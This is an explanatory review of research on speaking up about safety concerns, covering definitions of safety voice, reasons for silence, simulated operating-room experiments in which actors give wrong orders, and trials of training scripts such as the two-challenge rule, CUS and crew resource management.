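# Speaking up about safety concerns in hospitals, aviation and engineering

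## What speaking up about safety means, and why people stay silent

People who work with drugs, aircraft, machinery or other dangerous things often notice a hazard before the person in charge does. For example, a nurse watches a doctor draw a drug into a syringe and thinks the dose looks about ten times too large. She may ask about it, hint at it, or assume that the doctor knows something she doesn't. Researchers call telling someone about a hazard *safety voice*. They have studied it mostly in hospitals, and less often in aviation, construction, transport and the oil industry. Most of these researchers ask why people in the nurse's position keep quiet. A few ask what happens when people do speak up, and their findings point to a different account of accidents, in which someone gave a warning and nobody acted on it.

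### Voice, silence and listening

*Perceived Organizational Support for Safety and Employee Safety Voice* (Tucker, Chmiel and Turner, 2008), a survey of 213 city bus drivers in Britain, defined safety voice as "communication motivated toward changing perceived unsafe working conditions". Later researchers have borrowed this definition widely. It covers both formal and informal channels, and the listener can be a supervisor, a coworker, a union official or someone in government. Because the conditions only have to be perceived as unsafe, a driver who reports a brake fault has used safety voice even if the mechanic finds nothing wrong.

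In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) drew on the definitions in 48 articles to write a new definition of safety voice. They define it as explicit, voluntary communication to someone of equal or higher rank, meant to improve a situation the speaker perceives as unsafe. This includes patients and passengers as well as employees, but excludes a senior person's warning to a junior. They also separate safety voice from *employee voice*, the broader habit of making suggestions at work. Safety voice responds to a hazard, which a proposal for smoother paperwork does not, and whether people speak depends partly on how likely, severe and fast-moving that hazard is. Unlike a report of fraud, a safety concern can arise without anyone having done wrong.

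The definitions all involve telling others about a perceived hazard to prevent physical harm. *Safety silence* is having such a concern and not voicing it. A nurse who never looked at the syringe is not silent in this sense, because she has no concern to withhold. *Safety listening* is how the recipient responds, whether by acting on the concern, acknowledging it, ignoring it or rejecting it.

People can also speak up and stay silent at the same time. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who makes a bland remark about workplace behavior instead of naming the colleague who behaved badly. Some researchers call the safety version of this *muted* voice, as when a nurse asks "is that a new vial?" without stating the concern behind the question.

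Researchers agree little on what speaking up about safety means. In *Safety voice concept clean-up*, Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood (2025) examined 86 studies and found that a quarter did not define safety voice and another 27 percent defined it only vaguely. None of the definitions specified what kind of hazard the speaker was responding to. Researchers also disagreed about whether the concern has to be raised with someone more senior, and whether a written incident report counts. Some treated speaking up as a free choice, and a few as a legal duty in certain situations.

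The definition of speaking up matters because it determines what a questionnaire measures. One item on the bus drivers' scale reads "I make suggestions about how safety can be improved". A driver could agree strongly without ever having made a *challenge*, which means telling a colleague, usually a senior one, that a decision or action looks wrong. Findings about people who make suggestions may not apply to the nurse with the syringe.

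### Four steps between a hazard and a response

A warning prevents harm only if someone notices the hazard, judges it worth raising, and voices it, and the listener then acts on it. *Investigating voice in action teams* (Krenz and Burtscher, 2020) illustrates the last step with a surgeon about to cut into the wrong leg, where a nurse's objection saves the patient only if the surgeon reacts to it.

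The syringe case can go wrong at any of these points. The nurse may be looking at a monitor and miss the dose. She may see it and conclude that the doctor changed the prescription. She may feel fairly sure it is wrong and say nothing. Or she may ask "is that the right amount?", hear "yes, it's fine", and watch the injection go in. The patient receives the same overdose in all four cases. Unless somebody wrote the question down, the hospital's records will probably look the same, and an investigator could easily file all four under "staff failed to speak up".

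The remedies have little in common, however. Clearer labels help people notice a problem, and better knowledge of doses helps them judge it. Assertiveness training, which airlines teach as part of crew resource management (CRM), helps them voice it. None of these remedies affects how the doctor responds to the question.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why it matters which step fails. Suppose noticing, judging, voicing and listening each go right four times in five, given that the step before did. A hazard then gets a response in 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Training that got everyone with a concern to voice it would raise that to 51 percent, because failures in noticing, judging and listening would remain.

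Paul and colleagues found that 77 percent of the studies on speaking up looked only at the speaker, 5 percent only at the listener, and the rest at both. The literature therefore offers many reasons why people stay silent and few why others fail to listen, but this imbalance is little evidence of which problem is more common.

### Fear and futility

People who keep a concern to themselves tend to say they did so because speaking up would either leave them worse off or change nothing.

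Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees whom they had recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it important. The interviewees could give several reasons:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| A reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
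| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Futility: speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as loss of a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

Formal punishment comes fairly low on this list. People worried more about their standing with colleagues. One woman at a consulting firm asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?" Milliken and colleagues speculate that this fear could be well founded. Once coworkers think of someone as a troublemaker, they may read that person's next question as more trouble and stop passing on information, making the person's job harder.

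These were office workers, though, and their unspoken issues included incompetent bosses, pay and office procedures. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give for staying silent, but weak evidence of what a person does when somebody else may die.

The review by Noort and colleagues deals more directly with physical danger. Across the studies it covers, high workload turned up 15 times as an influence on safety voice, fear of consequences 13 times and a sense of futility 5 times. These counts reflect what researchers asked about, so they don't measure how strong each influence is. Two of the 13 findings on fear also linked it to more speaking up, not less.

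Newer research on employees in general suggests that a sense of futility keeps people silent more than fear does. SIOP, a professional society for organizational psychologists, points to evidence from 2022 that apathy may be more common than fear. CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, reports that some research finds futility inhibits people more than fear. Neither statement is about safety in particular, so it remains unclear which reason matters more for safety concerns.

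Both reasons may also stem from a sense of powerlessness. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which this feeling played a key role in silence. A person with little power plausibly has more to lose by speaking and less chance of changing anything.

### Psychological safety

Much of the research on fear draws on the idea of *psychological safety*, which Edmondson (1999) developed for groups in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. It is a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, meaning that members expect the others not to embarrass, reject or punish someone for raising a problem. People usually take this belief for granted and seldom discuss it. In Edmondson's earlier study of how hospital teams handled drug errors, two nurses in the same hospital gave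 her opposite accounts. One said of mistakes that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while the other said "You get put on trial!"

A team can have high standards and blunt arguments and still be psychologically safe, though people easily confuse psychological safety with friendliness. Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from permissiveness and also from cohesiveness, since a close-knit group can be the hardest place to disagree.

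She tested the idea in 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, where 427 members answered items such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Members of the same team tended to agree and to differ from other teams, which supports treating the belief as a property of the team. Teams that scored higher also did more of what she calls learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's behavior and 0.60 when outside observers rated it. The first figure is probably higher partly because the same people answered both sets of questions.

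A correlation of 0.60 is still large, but it comes from one furniture company and involves a broader behavior than speaking up about safety. It also doesn't show whether safety produces openness or the reverse. Frazier and colleagues later pooled many studies in a 2017 analysis. According to a summary by the State of Michigan, the analysis supported most of the expected links, though many were only moderate in strength.

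Edmondson argued that team members deciding whether to reveal an error need more than psychological safety, the belief that the team won't reject them. They also need to believe that the team can do something useful with the information. She calls this second belief team efficacy, and it is close to the opposite of futility. Once she had accounted for psychological safety, team efficacy did not improve predictions of members' own ratings of learning behavior, but it did help predict the observers' ratings.

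### A worked illustration

Milliken and colleagues liken the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs outcomes by how likely they are. Schwappach and Gehring, who studied cancer wards in Switzerland and whom Paul and colleagues quote, describe something similar: an "internal calculus" with a threshold of likelihood and severity. The following version is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measured law. A person speaks if

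p × e × H > C

where p is the chance that the hazard is real, e the chance that speaking changes the outcome, H the harm at stake, and C the personal cost of speaking, in the same units as H.

Suppose the nurse puts the chance of a real overdose at p = 0.1, the harm at H = 100 and the awkwardness of questioning the doctor at C = 4. If she thinks the doctor will check the dose half the time (e = 0.5), the expected benefit of speaking up is 5, which is more than C, so she speaks. If she has learned from experience that this doctor checks only three times in ten (e = 0.3), the benefit falls to 3 and she stays silent. The doctor has threatened nobody and speaking up is no more awkward than before, so the doctor's poor listening alone explains her silence.

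Other combinations show how fear and futility interact:

| Situation | e | C | p × e × H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive listener | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Speaks |
| Inattentive listener | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | Silent |
| Attentive listener who resents questions | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Silent |
| Inattentive listener, low cost of speaking | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | Speaks |
| Listener who almost never acts, low cost of speaking | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Silent |

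An observer who saw only the last column could not tell whether a nurse was fearful or resigned. The bottom row also suggests that psychological safety is a limited remedy, because making it safer to speak may bring out very few extra warnings where listeners almost never act.

With e = 0.5, H = 100 and C = 4, the inequality favors speaking whenever p is above 0.08, so the nurse should speak even if eleven of every twelve such warnings turn out to be wrong. Noort and colleagues make the general point that when harm is large compared with the downside of speaking, rational people will raise many false alerts for each correct one. But a doctor who hears eleven mistaken warnings may listen less closely to the twelfth, which would lower e and give the next nurse less reason to speak.

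The formula leaves out a good deal. The patient suffers the harm while the nurse faces the consequences of speaking up, so H has to mean the harm as she weighs it, and distant or invisible harm tends to weigh less. Paul and colleagues cite a study in which hospital-acquired infections seemed less "dramatic" to staff than surgery on the wrong site. But a nurse who believes that her profession obliges her to object may do so even with no hope of changing the outcome.

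People also don't calculate afresh each time. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had often learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others, and fear may bring bad examples to mind more readily than good ones, which inflates C. Among the bus drivers Tucker and colleagues studied, company support was linked to more speaking up about safety only through coworker support. Under time pressure, people may not weigh the options at all, because the injection is over before the nurse has decided what to say.

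### What each kind of evidence can show

In a simulation, experimenters can plant an error, so they know there is something to object to, and then observe who objects and what they say. But they can't ethically put anyone in real danger, and participants may behave differently when they know that no patient will die and no career depends on the outcome.

Accident records describe situations in which people faced real danger and had real careers at stake. But a warning that works usually leaves no accident to investigate, so researchers cannot use these records to calculate what share of warnings succeed. Cockpit recordings also capture only what people said aloud, which makes it hard to distinguish a pilot who kept quiet about a worry from one who had none.

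Surveys and interviews can uncover those unspoken worries, but they rely on memory and on people's willingness to admit that they kept quiet. Because speaking up is admired, some respondents will remember their behavior more favorably than they should. In Noort and colleagues' review, 40 of the 50 studies relied on people's later reports of their own behavior, so the review's average estimate that people voice 44 percent of their concerns calls for some caution. Krenz and Burtscher looked only at quantitative studies of teams such as surgical and flight crews, and found a more even mix of 13 surveys and 12 simulations. Only one of their 26 studies took place in the field.

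## Experiments in which a senior clinician gives a wrong order

Some researchers stage an obvious mistake by a senior clinician to see what junior clinicians do. They put a trainee in a realistic operating room, with a computerized mannequin as the patient, and simulate an emergency. An actor playing the senior doctor then makes a serious scripted error and persists with it. The nurses and surgeons in the room are often actors too. Researchers usually tell the trainee that the session is about something else, such as teamwork, because people who know they are being tested on standing up to authority will probably do it. Raters later watch a video of the session and score how firmly the trainee objected.

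Many of the scripts use a failed *intubation*. A patient under general anesthetic often cannot breathe unaided, so the anesthesiologist passes a tube into the windpipe. If a few attempts fail, the doctor should stop and give oxygen another way, such as through a face mask. In these scripts, the doctor keeps trying while the patient's oxygen level falls. Mercer (2020), in *Advances in Human Factors in Complex Trauma and Emergency Anaesthesia*, recounts the real case of Elaine Bromiley, a 37-year-old who died in 2005 after senior doctors kept trying and failing to intubate her. Other staff in the room knew that the doctors were departing from national guidelines but did not challenge them.

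### Scoring an objection

Most raters use some version of the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale. Advocacy here means stating a concern, and inquiry means asking about the other person's reasoning. Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, adapted the scale to a failed intubation. In their version, "sats" is the patient's blood oxygen level:

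| Score | What the trainee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | |
| 2 | Hints at the problem | "sats are 89%" |
| 3 | States a concern or asks a question | "I am concerned about the low sats" |
| 4 | Does so repeatedly and opens a discussion | "Can we talk about the low sats?" |
| 5 | States the problem and the remedy plainly | Tells the doctor that four attempts have failed, the patient is getting worse and it is time to use the mask |

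Canadian researchers have used a version of the scale that goes up to 6. In both versions, a higher score means a firmer challenge, but not necessarily a more useful warning. A trainee who reads out a falling oxygen level ten times gets a 2, although an attentive doctor might need to hear it only once.

### The refused transfusion

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, recruited 49 anesthesia trainees at two Ontario universities. Each trainee cared for a simulated patient, a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood. During a crisis, an actor playing the senior anesthesiologist told the trainee to transfuse the patient anyway. The trainees believed the actor was a new staff member they could expect to work with on their next rotation, so an argument seemed likely to have consequences after the session.

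The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to work with one of two casts of actors. Wong (2015), in *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*, describes the actors in one cast as formal and impersonal with each other, and those in the other as informal and friendly. The friendlier cast made no measurable difference. Median challenge scores were similar, and most trainees in both groups checked the blood and gave it even though they knew the patient had refused it.

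Experience mattered more. Final-year trainees tended to challenge the order effectively, while the typical second-year trainee objected weakly, by asking a question or stating a concern, and then complied. According to the US government's summary of the trial by Sydor and colleagues, most trainees did not question the order at all. That is probably too strong, at least for the second-years.

The scenario is also an awkward test of speaking up about safety, because giving the blood violated the patient's wishes but might have kept the patient alive. A trainee could have thought the order wrong and still hesitated to block it. Beament and Mercer call such situations "grey" and argue that a trainee's silence in them may reflect the ambiguity of the case rather than an inability to challenge a senior clinician.

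An interviewer who had no authority over the trainees then interviewed 44 of them. All of them described a steep hierarchy in the operating room. One recalled arriving early on the first day of training to prepare the drugs for the first patient. The senior anesthesiologist threw the drugs in the garbage and didn't speak to the trainee until after lunch. At one of the universities, trainees kept a secret book on how each senior anesthesiologist liked things done.

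Many trainees dealt with the transfusion order by treating it as someone else's responsibility. One connected and hung the bag of blood but did not think he had "given blood", because the decision was somebody else's. Another felt like a guest in the senior's operating room. A third cared most that regulators would never find him ultimately responsible. Others objected "in the form of a question" so that the senior wouldn't take it as a challenge.

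The researchers suspect that trainees stay deferential partly because deference rarely does harm. Senior doctors are usually right, and when they aren't, other safeguards often catch the mistake. In terms of the earlier inequality, p is normally low, and a trainee who has learned to assume a low p may keep assuming it even when the senior is wrong. The interviews contained no account of a strong challenge making things worse, though trainees seemed to fear this. Strong challenges were rare, so the lack of such accounts is only mild evidence that the fear is exaggerated.

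The researchers compared the five highest and five lowest scorers and had the impression that the high scorers thought more about the patient, while the low scorers thought more about how a challenge would affect themselves. Some trainees said they would still avoid conflict with a senior, even though the researchers had just taught them how to challenge one. Others defended the hierarchy, saying that somebody has to be in charge in a crisis and that senior staff know the most.

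People gave all of these explanations after the event, and people don't always know why they held back. The Human Diver's *Authority gradient* quotes another simulation study, in which researchers asked participants why they had not challenged the attending physician. The largest group, 37 percent, had no answer, and only 12 percent mentioned the physician's authority.

### When the mistake is clear

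Beament and Mercer chose the failed intubation because it leaves little room for ethical doubt. They ran the scenario with 13 first- and second-year anesthesia trainees in northwest England. All 13 challenged the doctor in some way. All seven second-years reached the top score, but only two of the six first-years did. In the debriefing, every trainee said they had known the doctor was mismanaging the case.

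Second-years first objected after an average of 68 seconds, only slightly sooner than first-years, who took 78. But the average time to a top-grade challenge was 173 seconds for second-years and 272 for first-years. Most of the delay came between the first objection and one firm enough to stop the doctor. Eleven of the trainees also used their hands, taking away the laryngoscope (the instrument for seeing into the throat), putting the mask on the patient's face or raising a palm to signal "stop". Most trainees remembered four or five attempts at intubation, when the doctor had made as many as eleven.

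Beament and Mercer suggest that British trainees did better than Canadian ones because of the publicity around Elaine Bromiley's death and the simulation courses that their region requires. That is possible, but the British scenario was also clearer than the transfusion scenario, and 13 people in one region are too few to draw conclusions about two countries. Mercer acknowledges that the study was too small to test the difference between first-years and second-years statistically.

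In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) staged a similar emergency with 59 Canadian students training as respiratory therapists or paramedics. They counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor to stop, not questions or suggestions. By that standard, 38 students (64 percent) challenged the doctor and 21 did not, although all of them realized that the patient was in danger.

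The 21 students who did not challenge the doctor still spoke up. On average they asked or suggested something four times and read out the oxygen level five times, while the students who did challenge the doctor did each of these three times. The sessions of the 21 also lasted longer, 123 seconds on average compared with 77, so the two groups spoke up at about the same rate. The groups differed in how they worded their concerns. One student told the doctor that the oxygen level was 74 percent and then added, "I think that's a little low".

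The actor had instructions to brush off remarks like this and, at some point, to say "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". Some students backed away from the bed when they heard it. All 21 who never challenged the doctor had heard the line, but so had 28 of the 38 who did. One of those 28 replied that "we're all responsible for the patient's condition". The other ten challengers objected before the actor could use the line. Because instructors chose when the actor said it, the experiment can't show how many people it silenced.

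Violato and colleagues did randomize the presence of a relative. For half the students, another actor played the patient's distraught sister, who asked questions and talked to the patient. The researchers expected this distraction to make challenges rarer, but among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor with the sister present and 6 of 20 without her. The paramedic students showed no significant difference. Perhaps a distraught relative makes the harm harder to ignore, which would raise H in the inequality, but the experiment needs repeating because nobody predicted this result.

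A small study in obstetrics helps explain why trainees can feel that they have spoken up when they have only reported a finding. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, had eight trainees care for a woman in labor whose baby's heart tracing called for an urgent cesarean. The senior doctor, played by an older trainee, declined to act. In interviews, the trainees described three ways of responding. Some reported the tracing and considered their duty done, since the decision was now the senior's. Others tried to lead the senior to the right conclusion without appearing to distrust her judgment, and one deliberately avoided words as explicit as "this baby might die". A few were ready to confront the senior or start moving the patient to surgery. Trainees moved to this last approach when they felt personally responsible for the patient.

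### Does the senior's manner make a difference?

The friendly cast in the transfusion experiment changed the mood of the whole room, whereas *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) varied only the behavior of the senior anesthesiologist, who was either strict and excluding or open and inclusive. Thirty-four trainees worked with one version or the other in an airway emergency, and each had four scripted opportunities to challenge a clearly wrong decision. The median best score was 3.5 with the open senior and 3.0 with the strict one. Friedman and colleagues reported no significant effect. At p = 0.06, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a hundred.

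That result is only weak evidence that the senior's manner makes no difference. With about 17 people in each group, a trial would detect a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) only about 30% of the time. But if the open manner helped, it didn't help much. Even with the approachable senior, half of the trainees scored 3.5 or lower on a scale that runs to 6.

Explicit encouragement seems to have a much larger effect. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, a basic rule of keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged some students with lines such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the others with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions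 for next time." The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82 percent) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) of the discouraged ones. Given the small sample, the true difference probably lies between 30 and 75 percentage points.

Encouragement may have worked when a more open manner had little effect partly because the surgery trial compared encouragement with discouragement. It had no neutral group, so the whole gap could in principle come from students obeying an instruction to save their questions. With a surgeon who said nothing either way, 75 percent of students might have spoken up, which would mean that discouragement lowered the rate, or 35 percent, which would mean that encouragement raised it. Hospitals would draw different lessons from each result.

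The two trials also set different standards. A student who asked "shouldn't we burn it first?" and held off cutting counted as a complete success. In the airway trial, the same sort of question would score about 3, roughly what the typical trainee got with either senior. A leader's manner could therefore have a large effect on whether people question an order at all and a small effect on how hard they press the point, which would reconcile the results.

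Differences between the participants probably contributed too. The medical students had just learned the rule, had a single yes-or-no decision to make, and had little reason to think the surgeon knew of an exception. Anesthesia trainees have spent years learning that seniors do things differently and sometimes break rules for good reasons. In Beament and Mercer's study, trainees thought it was sometimes acceptable for senior doctors to depart from guidelines. A trial that gave both groups the same task, with encouraging, neutral and discouraging seniors, could separate these explanations.

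Other work on what leaders say is consistent with encouragement having an effect. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, studied teams of mixed professions and found that people spoke up more when the leader used inclusive language. But they looked at work-related ideas as well as concerns, so their finding covers much more than challenges to a wrong order.

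The senior clinician's gender may also affect how people challenge a wrong order. In *Gender, power and leadership* (Pattni, Bould and Hayter, 2017), 29 respiratory therapists each assisted a male or female actor playing an anesthesiologist who made wrong decisions in an airway emergency. Therapists challenged the woman more often and more firmly. The median score for a therapist's best challenge was 4 with the woman and 3 with the man, and the median total for all of a therapist's challenges was 11 with the woman and 4 with the man. It isn't clear whether therapists found her more approachable or had less respect for her authority, and in a trial this small the actors' personalities could account for some of the difference.

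Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* describes a trial that tested the effect of rudeness rather than a wrong order. Researchers put anesthesia trainees in a simulated operation with hidden bleeding, some of them alongside an actor playing an impatient surgeon. They analyzed 67 sessions from three hospitals. In the normal environment, 91 percent of trainees performed well enough to pass, compared with 64 percent in the rude one. Trainees facing rudeness scored lower on vigilance, diagnosis and communication.

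This suggests that a hostile senior can impair trainees' performance before they have a concern to raise. Inviting trainees to speak freely won't help if they have missed the bleeding. Those in the rude group also rated their own performance about as highly as the other trainees rated theirs, so a survey of self-rated performance would have missed most of the problem.

Trainees also tend to hold back when they witness mistreatment. *Get Over It*, a study of 32 surgery trainees in Montreal, staged harassment instead of a medical error. The trainees most often responded passively. They often delayed stepping in, or reassured the victim without confronting the harasser.

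### Telling silence from lack of concern

In the airway studies, researchers make the danger obvious and, in some cases, ask trainees about it afterwards, to find out whether those who stayed silent were concerned. *The behavioural nature of safety voice* (Noort, 2020) reports twelve experiments with 1,222 people in all, far more than in any of the hospital simulations. The experiments used a laboratory set-up called "Walking the Plank", which exposes participants to an apparent hazard. As part of the method, researchers record what participants say about the hazard and find out whether it worried them.

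Suppose 100 people encounter a hazard and 60 say nothing. If 50 of those 60 were worried, the main problem is that worried people didn't speak, and making it easier to speak could help a great deal. If only 10 were worried, the main problem is that people didn't see the danger, and encouraging them to speak would do little until they saw it. Researchers who recorded only who spoke couldn't tell these cases apart, because 60 percent stayed silent in both.

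Noort also found that silence comes in degrees, depending on how much of their concern people voice. This fits the students who read out oxygen levels but never told the doctor to stop. When researchers count people only as speaking up or staying silent, how they classify such cases can change the result a good deal. Violato and colleagues counted these students as failing to challenge. Under a looser standard, almost everyone in that study would have counted as speaking up.

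Concern is hard to measure. Asking people beforehand whether something worries them may draw their attention to it. If they are asked afterwards, hindsight can affect their answers, since few will say that an obvious danger didn't bother them. Speaking up in a laboratory also has no effect on a person's career, so Noort's experiments are less realistic than an operating room, though they have more participants and a cleaner measure.

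### How far to trust a staged emergency

The hospital experiments are small. Garber and colleagues had 8 participants, and the rudeness trial, the largest, analyzed 67 sessions. Trials this small can detect very large effects, like the one in the surgery trial, but will miss many modest ones. They can also exaggerate an effect, because only a big difference reaches significance in a small trial. Each trial used a single scenario, so its result may depend on details of the script.

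One such detail is how long the researchers let the emergency run. Violato and colleagues aimed to stop it after about two minutes. In Beament and Mercer's study, even the second-years took almost three minutes on average to make a top-grade challenge. If their sessions had ended at two minutes, many of the successes would probably have counted as failures. Neither limit is obviously right, since a patient without oxygen can't wait indefinitely for a trainee to become assertive.

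Trainees may object less than they would in a real case because no patient is at risk, or more because arguing has few consequences for them. Deceiving them about the senior's identity reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it. Most of the trainees in the transfusion study said they would have done the same in a real case, but people are often wrong about how they would behave. Some trainees may also see through the deception. Violato and colleagues excluded one student, a psychology graduate, who had guessed what the experiment was about. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, mainly a test of training, avoided deception by telling participants its purpose, so it measured how people speak up when they know they should.

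The simulations also remove options that people have at work. In a real hospital, a trainee who cannot persuade the senior doctor may fetch someone else, but in most of these experiments nobody else was available. One of the obstetrics trainees pointed out that a labor ward would have had a charge nurse to turn to.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that the actor playing the senior is told not to listen. The experiments show how hard a junior will push against a senior who ignores the first few warnings. They can't show how often real seniors ignore those warnings, which has to be studied through observation and recordings of real emergencies. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that the junior's silence would have harmed a patient. Beament and Mercer's trainees first objected after little more than a minute, but the patient didn't get oxygen again until four to six minutes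 had passed. If the senior had stopped at the first objection, the patient would have been spared at least three minutes without oxygen, without any trainee having to be more assertive.

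## Trials of training staff to speak up

Most programs that train hospital staff to speak up teach them how to word a concern. The courses often include a short script to use when a senior colleague dismisses the first remark. Two common scripts are the *two-challenge rule* and *CUS*.

### What the courses teach

Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, traces the two-challenge rule to the army's aviation manual. Under the rule, a crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe calls it out, then calls it out again if there is no response. After two unanswered challenges, the crew member may take over the colleague's critical duties. According to APSF, a foundation for safety in anesthesia, the rule was a response to accidents in which copilots had not successfully challenged the pilot.

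A nurse can't take over an operation, so hospitals need a different last step. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, tells staff to go up the chain of command instead. The nurse with the syringe might use the rule like this (the wording is invented):

1. She voices the concern: "That looks like ten times the usual dose. Can we check it?"
2. If the doctor ignores her or the answer doesn't settle the worry, she says it again, more firmly: "I still think this is ten times too much. Please don't inject it until we've checked."
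3. If the doctor carries on, she turns to a supervisor and tells the whole team: "I've asked the charge nurse to come and look at this dose."

AHRQ advises using the rule only when someone may be at high risk of harm. The rule also requires the person challenged to acknowledge the concern.

CUS stands for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue", and the speaker uses them in that order. In a role-play from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon removing a gallbladder notices the patient's blood pressure falling and tells the anesthesiologist, "I am concerned about the blood pressure." The anesthesiologist replies that it's fine. The pressure keeps dropping, so the surgeon says "I'm really uncomfortable", stops operating and offers to call for help. When the anesthesiologist dismisses this too, the surgeon says "This is a safety issue" and asks for a second anesthesiologist.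 AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* compares the words to "danger" and "caution" signs, which catch people's attention because everyone knows what they mean. A doctor who has never learned the code may not recognize "I'm uncomfortable" as a warning.

Instructors often combine these scripts with advocacy-inquiry, the approach that raters score in the simulations. A physician writing for KevinMD (2013) describes a patient whose blood pressure fell during surgery. An explicit question prompted the surgeons to explore the area, and they found a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, blocking blood from returning to the heart. A vaguer remark about the blood pressure might not have prompted them to look.

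Beament and Mercer observed that trainees objected after about a minute but took several minutes to object firmly. The scripts could plausibly shorten that delay.

### Three trials with different results

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule*, found that residents challenged other physicians more after instruction than before it.

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) had less success with experienced doctors. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, they randomized 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions who were on a mandatory crisis management course. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then went through a simulated case, while the other 36 took the workshop after the case. The case gave each doctor a reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist.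 The two groups did not differ significantly in speaking up in any of the three situations.

Another trial targeted all 60 second-year respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta. Researchers told the students its purpose instead of deceiving them. All the students had classroom teaching that included CUS, and about half also played a computer simulation in which they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a severe asthma attack properly. Two weeks later, the students faced an anesthesiologist who kept trying to intubate a deteriorating patient, and they had to make three direct challenges to succeed. Eighteen of the 23 students who had used the computer simulation succeeded, as did 19 of the 27 who hadn't. Six months later, with 34 students left, the success rate was 56 percent in both groups.

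| Trial | Participants | Comparison | When testing took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith and colleagues | Residents | The same residents before instruction | After instruction | More challenges to other physicians |
| Raemer and colleagues | 71 practicing anesthesiologists | Doctors who had not yet taken the workshop | During the same course | No significant difference |
| Respiratory therapy trial | 50 students, then 34 | Students with classroom teaching but no computer simulation | Two weeks and six months | No significant difference |

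The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. When researchers compare residents with their own earlier performance, some of the improvement may come from practice in the simulator. The respiratory therapy trial may instead understate the benefit of training, because its control group already knew CUS. It therefore can't show whether teaching the script is better than teaching nothing.

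Both null results are also imprecise. With about 35 people in each group, the Boston trial had only a little over a 50% chance of detecting a moderate effect. In the Alberta trial, the computer simulation raised the success rate by an estimated 8 percentage points after two weeks, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 16-point fall to a 32-point rise.

Seniority may matter too. The Boston anesthesiologists had years of established habits, and the hurdles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for experience and expected repercussions. A 50-minute workshop is unlikely to remove those. But they also said that having a script helped, so the workshop may have been useful but not enough to change what they did.

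The best hint that more training would help came from an unplanned comparison in the Alberta trial. At one college, 19 of 20 students succeeded in the first test, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. When the researchers asked why, they learned that an instructor at the stronger college had championed speaking up from the start of the program and practiced it with students in frequent simulations. Nobody at the other college had a similar role. This explanation came after the results, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned students to colleges, so other differences could account for the gap. Still, the gap was far larger than the one between students who did and didn't use the computer simulation.

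In the test at six months, students often missed the safety breaches. A doctor inserting a tube into an artery broke sterile procedure three times, the last time by retrieving the tube from a garbage can. Only five students identified the unclean gloves as a breach, six identified the non-sterile pad and 15 identified the retrieval from the garbage can. Some students looked straight at the doctor during a breach and said nothing. In the debriefings, they couldn't remember seeing it, though almost all knew why it was wrong once someone told them. A script for speaking up could not have helped these students, because they hadn't noticed anything to speak up about.

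### Crew resource management

Airlines teach juniors to challenge captains as one part of CRM, so evaluations of CRM measure much more than speaking up. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, pooled 16 evaluations and separated the results by level:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Reactions | Participants responded positively |
| Attitudes | Large effect |
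| Knowledge | Medium effect |
| Behavior | Large effect |
| Accidents | Not among the outcomes analyzed |

The large effect on behavior is encouraging, but CRM behavior covers teamwork in general, so a crew could improve on it without the copilot challenging the captain more often.

The trials do not use accidents as an outcome, partly because accidents are so rare. If untrained crews had one accident per million flights and training cut that by a third, researchers would need roughly 120 million flights with trained crews and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They have instead looked for indirect evidence, for example by comparing cockpit recordings from before and after crew resource management (CRM) training.

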